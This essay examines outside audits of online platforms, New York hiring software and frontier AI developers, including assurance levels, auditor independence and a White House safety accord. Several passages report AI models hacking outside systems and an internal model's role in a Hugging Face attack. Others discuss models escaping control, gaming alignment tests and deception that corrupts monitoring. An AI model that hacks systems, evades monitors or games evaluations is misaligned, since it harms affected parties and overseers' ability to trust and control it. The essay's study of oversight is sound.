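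To count as independent under Article 37 of the Act, an auditor cannot have sold the platform related non-audit services in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the year after. It cannot audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It must also have relevant expertise, and the platform must give it access to data and premises. But the platform picks the auditor, and the Act does not stop it from picking another after a bad report.

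Auditors grade compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and also give an overall opinion. If that opinion isn't positive, they must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Within a month, the platform must explain in a report how it will carry out each recommendation, or why it won't and what it will do instead.

The platform publishes both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential or security-sensitive information, but it must send the full versions to the Commission and the national regulator and explain the removals. These public authorities can therefore check the redactions, which a British parliamentary committee could not do with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

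KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some platforms itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well the system works, but its counts are useful. In the second round 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, about the same share as in the first. Grades on individual obligations improved:

| Grade on individual obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
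|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall grade gives little information because failing one obligation is normally enough to make it negative. If an audit covered 80 obligations and a platform had a 3% chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 91% chance of a negative overall grade.

The improvement on individual obligations also calls for some caution. Four services were new in 2025, so the two years don't cover the same set of services. Each year's percentages add up to 100, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor fails a platform on an obligation one year and reaches no conclusion on it the next, the share of negative grades falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

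Platforms fixed some problems. KPMG reports that they added contact points and supported more languages, though often only midway through the audit year. Some auditors used a separate grade for faults that platforms corrected during the audit. Negative opinions on recommender systems, which choose what users see, disappeared in the second round. But 43% of reports gave a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly told people their decisions on reported content and how to challenge them. KPMG found limited evidence of lasting fixes in this area.

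Platforms have still not published all the reports from the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to check users' ages across its site, arguing that checks would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and failed the site on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

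### X changes its auditor

FTI had also audited X, formerly Twitter, in the first round. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that X was the only one of 19 services to receive negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender systems, moderation and advertising. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

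X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It said that the rules were unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating X, might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO. Some other European audit rules require companies to change auditors, so the change is not suspicious in itself. But X could expect BDO to be easier on it, because BDO belongs to an industry group that tells auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is investigating. BDO did so, and X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in 2025.

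The industry group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. That is a good reason for an auditor to state what its opinion is based on, but not a very good reason to give no opinion. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on the systemic risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. As a result, the public learned least from the audits about companies that the regulator already had reason to suspect.

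Even auditors who gave an opinion mostly checked procedures. At least three recommended clearer internal policies on when a platform should assess a new feature's risks before launch, but none of the three said that a particular feature should have had such an assessment. Albert argues that this leaves platforms largely free to set the standards they are judged by, much as Facebook did with PwC.

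It is hard to find any effect of the audits on enforcement. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations by January 2026. It had concluded three of them, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X for breaching transparency rules. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023, about a year before FTI's audit came out, so the audit could not have prompted the investigation. FTI's findings might still have helped the Commission's staff, but there is no clear public evidence that they did.

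The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, had given no opinion on how the platform managed systemic risks. The Commission can evidently punish a platform without an auditor's opinion, but the yearly audits were supposed to provide extra scrutiny.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. Employers that use an automated tool to help hire or promote people must have an auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest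 in the employer or the vendor.

The audit calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most often selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

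*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used the hiring software it covers.

Other employers may have decided that their tools fell outside the law, which covers only a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters also read every application can argue that the score is only one factor among several. It does not have to explain to anyone why it decided the law didn't apply.

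Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. OpenAI similarly argued that GPT-4.1 didn't require a safety report when it released the model without one.

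The city did little to test employers' decisions. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)).

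Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, since applicants often don't know that software has screened them. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Those were the employers it most needed to find. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

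An employer that decides it is exempt never hires an auditor, so requiring auditors to be more independent would not have solved this problem. The city could instead require every employer that uses software to score applicants to file a short statement of whether the law covers the tool and why. Officials would then have a list of decisions to check.

### The case for starting early

Defenders of these systems can reasonably say that first attempts are always poor, and that companies, auditors and regulators have to learn somehow. There is some evidence of learning in Europe, where KPMG found that platforms' compliance staff understood the DSA much better in the second year and that general frameworks for assessing risk were now in place.

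Early audits also leave records. FTI's criticisms of X are still public even though X replaced the firm, so anyone can compare them with BDO's report. Scott and Jahangir describe a searchable library that Tech Policy Press has built from the published risk assessments and audits. Albert, who is otherwise critical, accepts that the audits give some basic visibility into what platforms do. But he worries that checking documents and internal controls could become the permanent standard.

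Facebook's case best supports the defence, because the FTC rewrote the assessor's terms in ways that addressed specific weaknesses in PwC's reports. But the change took seven years and a scandal affecting tens of millions of people. Meanwhile, PwC's 2017 report gave false reassurance, which can be worse than no report if a regulator relies on it. A weak early audit does less harm when the auditor states prominently who set the criteria and what the audit did not test.

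The Commission will soon have a chance to make similar corrections, because in December 2026 it began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the DSA, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. It could start by clarifying whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation, and by requiring its approval before a platform replaces an auditor that has just given it a failing assessment.

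## Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers

Auditors of online platforms and hiring software often had no clear rules on how much to check before giving an opinion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how thoroughly auditors check, as part of a plan for outside audits of frontier developers. Under the plan, an auditor would use deep access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards.

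Some proponents of auditing doubt that transparency alone is enough, because public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply beyond those conditions, or whether someone toned down unfavorable findings. They expect this problem to get worse, since developers may use some dangerous systems only internally and publish less about safeguards that criminals are trying to bypass.

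The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, though not every author endorses every claim. They know the practical obstacles better than most people, but many belong to organisations that would gain work and access if developers adopted the plan.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. They call this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might test a well-guarded public model and never see a riskier internal one, or the company might give the model a new tool a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and a company with a secure public service may leave its model weights easy to steal. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone would not have covered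 the internal model behind much of the Hugging Face attack.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be that neither error nor deliberate deception has distorted the audit's conclusion. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
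| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' internals, sample logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

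At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, but can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps in the company's policies. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get, which can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. An AAL-4 audit draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties, and should detect even fairly small hidden runs by a company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

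In January they considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given some investment. They were much less certain about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

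METR's autumn work at Anthropic was fairly close to AAL-2 in its length, interviews and internal data, but it covered only one question. AAL-2 also includes access to records of how a company allocates its computing power, which is similar to what METR was checking when Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. A company would then gain less by refusing, but the auditor would need enough independence to put the inference in writing.

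The levels would help readers most by making the limits of an audit obvious. Someone who saw "AAL-1" on a report would know that the auditor had mostly trusted the company, which the public could not easily tell from PwC's assessments of Facebook. But a level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the company's safety, so a company could do very badly in an AAL-4 audit. Developers might still advertise a high level as if it were a good grade.

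### Who pays and who chooses

The proposed safeguards on independence get stricter as the level rises. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 also requires auditors to avoid depending on a few clients for their income, disclose their terms of engagement and observe cooling-off periods before staff move between auditors and developers. AAL-3 is the first level that requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Standard terms of engagement are meant to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

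This order puts the weakest protection where the auditor relies most on the company's word, though it is understandable because stricter rules cost more and AAL-1 is supposed to be cheap. The Gujarat pollution audits were also cheap and routine, and false reports fell sharply after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and had others check the readings. Limits on an auditor's financial dependence on one client will also be hard to apply in such a small industry. An auditor with five clients that pay equally gets 20% of its income from each, and there may not be many more than five leading developers to audit.

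Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to the auditee-pays model need urgent exploration. The main candidates all have some record in other fields:

- **A levy on developers.** A central body could collect the money and assign the auditors. This is closest to the Gujarat reform, but with only a handful of competent AI auditors, the body would have to match them to the work instead of drawing names at random.
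- **A regulator's appointment.** The company would pay the bill but have no say in the choice, as when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority appoints a reviewer. This needs a regulator with the legal power to do it.
- **Public money.** Governments already fund Britain's AI Security Institute. Its staff do not depend on developers for pay, though politicians can cut the budget, as the PCAOB has found.
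- **Philanthropy.** METR's donors free it from fees, but not from needing Anthropic's permission to enter. Donors can also lose interest, and they may share the assessor's assumptions about which risks matter.

A levy looks the most promising, and cost is a poor argument against it. Two AAL-2 audits a year at each of ten developers would cost about $20 million at the proposal's lowest figure. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September. Even if the audits cost ten times as much, they would total less than 1% of the amount OpenAI was seeking.

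Cooling-off periods are harder to judge. The theft of the PCAOB's inspection lists supports them, because an employee who hoped to work at KPMG supplied some of the information. But the study of American bank examiners found no sign that hopes of a bank job made them lenient. A long cooling-off period could also drive away the few people able to do the work. A short one seems sensible, along with a separate rule against auditing a prospective employer.

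### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations do most of the auditing, because they think governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. But Britain's AI Security Institute found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, which shows that a government body can do some of this work well. The institute had difficulty checking the fix because of limited access rather than a lack of skill.

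Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, governments would still set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. To support this, they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. A government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors by tier and speciality. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good the audits are.

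Research on PCAOB inspections gives fairly good reason to expect closer oversight to improve audits. But PCAOB inspectors can choose from thousands of audits of listed companies. A body overseeing AI auditors might have only a few dozen a year, so it would find it much harder to tell a lenient auditor from one with a well-behaved client.

The threat to revoke accreditation may not be credible either. If only three organisations can carry out an AAL-2 audit, revoking one's accreditation leaves developers with two, and both may be fully booked. The accrediting body could instead publish its criticisms, bar named individuals, or make an auditor repeat the work at its own expense.

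Government approval of the body's standards would give it legitimacy, but would also let a hostile administration weaken it. The SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Funding the body through a levy fixed in law and giving its leaders long terms would make such interference harder, though Congress could still change the law.

### Licensed private verifiers

Another group of proposals offers developers legal protection in return for submitting to a private verifier. California's Senate considered one in 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. In that version, the Attorney General would license private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Attorney General could revoke its licence if the plan proved misleading. Certification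 would be voluntary for developers, and a certified developer could use the certificate as a defence if later sued over an injury or property damage.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, calls the verifiers "independent verification organizations". Governments would choose the outcomes they wanted, and competing verifiers would work out how to test for them. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could try to rebut that presumption.

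Supporters reasonably point out that a verifier can change its tests in weeks, while a legislature may need years to rewrite a technical rule. Legal protection also gives companies an incentive to take part, whereas METR's four-company pilot relied on their goodwill.

Verifiers may compete to be lenient. Suppose certification saves a developer $50 million in expected legal costs. A strict verifier requires $20 million of repairs first, and a lenient one requires $2 million. If both certificates give the same protection, the developer saves $18 million by choosing the lenient verifier. It would prefer the strict one only if it saw more than a 36% chance of losing the protection because the state acted against the lenient one (0.36 × $50 million = $18 million).

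Credit rating agencies faced this kind of competition before the 2008 financial crisis. A licensing authority could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers itself or having a second verifier repeat some tests. Fathom's presumption is safer than complete immunity because a court could still hear evidence that the certificate was worthless.

Even so, lawsuits under general law are a bigger financial threat to developers in California than SB 53's fines. If certificates weaken that threat and the verifiers turn out to be lenient, the public will have less protection than before. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower "safe harbor" that would protect researchers and auditors who test systems in good faith and follow best practice. That seems a better first step, since it would encourage scrutiny without shielding developers from lawsuits.

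### Insurers and government buyers

An audit can also affect a developer through its insurance. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers now exclude harm from AI because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood. Audits could give insurers the information they need to cover developers and offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), two of whose employees co-wrote the paper, has proposed an underwriting standard along these lines.

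Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that AIUC and the accountants' association AICPA now offer a joint service that combines an established type of examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai calls it promising, but her firm sells AI assurance.

Insurers could charge developers higher premiums after a bad audit, as they do for poorly rated nuclear plants, but this would probably work only for moderate losses. If a flaw raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra expected harm is $50 million a year. But if the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's extra expected cost is only $500,000 a year, and the premium will rise by roughly that amount. The developer would have little reason to pay for a $20 million repair. Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price, and nobody has a useful record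 of AI catastrophes.

Governments could require the companies they buy from to be audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for AI systems generally, with stricter requirements in health and defence, and also want suppliers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. A $200 million contract is worth 200 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and a developer could lose it before anyone got hurt. But a defence ministry that depends on one company's model may be reluctant to drop it over a bad audit. The requirement would be more credible if the contract specified in advance which findings would lead to its suspension.

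Investors could also put pressure on AI developers. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mine owners' shares fell by an average of 0.41% after they announced an imminent danger. If a bad finding caused the same fall at a company worth $2 trillion, it would cost investors about $8 billion. AI investors may react quite differently, particularly if they have already read a warning about existential risks.

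### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

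The fullest account of the text is in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and aim to stop models from hacking other systems.
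2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of reviewers, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

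The fourth layer is the most useful addition because it lets an assessor reach people with power over the company's managers. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Managers might find it harder to ignore a warning that had also gone to a board committee. But the committee would still be part of the company, and people with both the information and the power to act may wait too long, as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did.

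The phrase "as intended" weakens the third layer, because the company decides what it intends. If the company intends to monitor only agents that can reach the internet, an auditor could truthfully report that this monitoring works without asking whether other agents also need it. PwC similarly assessed Facebook against criteria Facebook had written.

Desai points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An assessor might have helped design the controls it examines, or might agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit's scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work. Her firm would benefit from demand for accredited auditors, but the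 accord does leave these points unspecified.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, so they will have a large part in writing the rules they are audited against. None of the four layers includes publishing the audit reports. A company could receive a damning report, pass it to the board committee and tell nobody else, even though the signatories say the layers will give the public confidence.

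The accord also provides no penalty. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law eventually. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

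Two signatories have since taken steps that fit the third layer. Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. But Amodei and Sam Altman had promised such access earlier in September, so the accord probably had little influence on these steps. Transluce's reports to a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation resemble the fourth layer. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced similar arrangements for embedded assessors, although Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot earlier in the year.

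### Evidence or verdicts

Four days before the signing, Ajeya Cotra (2026) questioned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* whether developers make enough precise claims for an auditor to verify. Cotra works at METR and helped produce its Hugging Face report, but was giving her own views. She thinks most companies' claims about the loss of human control over AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

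She would therefore have outsiders behave more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about the risks, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that the outsiders were not lying, but could judge the conclusions for themselves.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Developers could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could help write safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by hiring a lenient one. This would address a serious problem with licensed verifiers, because a lenient verifier would have to show the public how little it had tested.

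Her description of companies' claims is mostly fair, but it has exceptions. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was precise enough for METR to check and criticise. The European Code also requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, which should give auditors more to check. Even companies whose claims are mostly vague make some that an outsider could test, such as whether staff followed a written procedure before releasing a model.

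The main argument for expert verdicts is that some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model could help make a biological weapon, even if other scientists would find it useful. Many decision-makers also want a conclusion rather than the raw evidence. An insurer or a board member is unlikely to read thousands of agents' messages, and might misunderstand them.

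METR's reports show the strengths and limits of both approaches. Cotra writes of the Hugging Face report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". This may be nearly true of the agents' actions, because METR published many details and quotations. But OpenAI had withheld most of the passages that METR quoted from the agents' reasoning, so readers were interpreting only a selection of that reasoning. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out perfect transparency.

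In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. If it had withheld its verdict for that reason, the public would not have had a useful estimate of how quickly the company was improving its models.

Whether to publish evidence depends on its subject. Evidence about an incident, or about how well a monitoring system works, will often be safe to publish once the company has fixed any flaw it reveals, and other developers could then use it, as Cotra hopes. Evidence about methods that speed up AI research is more likely to have to stay confidential, so the public needs another way to check the assessor's judgement.

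A second assessor with the same access could review the first assessor's work and publish whether it agreed. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous practice, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve it only 4% of the time. But their mistakes would probably overlap, because AI evaluators come from a small community with similar training and views. The second team should therefore include people from outside that community, such as bank examiners or nuclear inspectors, even if they need time to learn how the models work.
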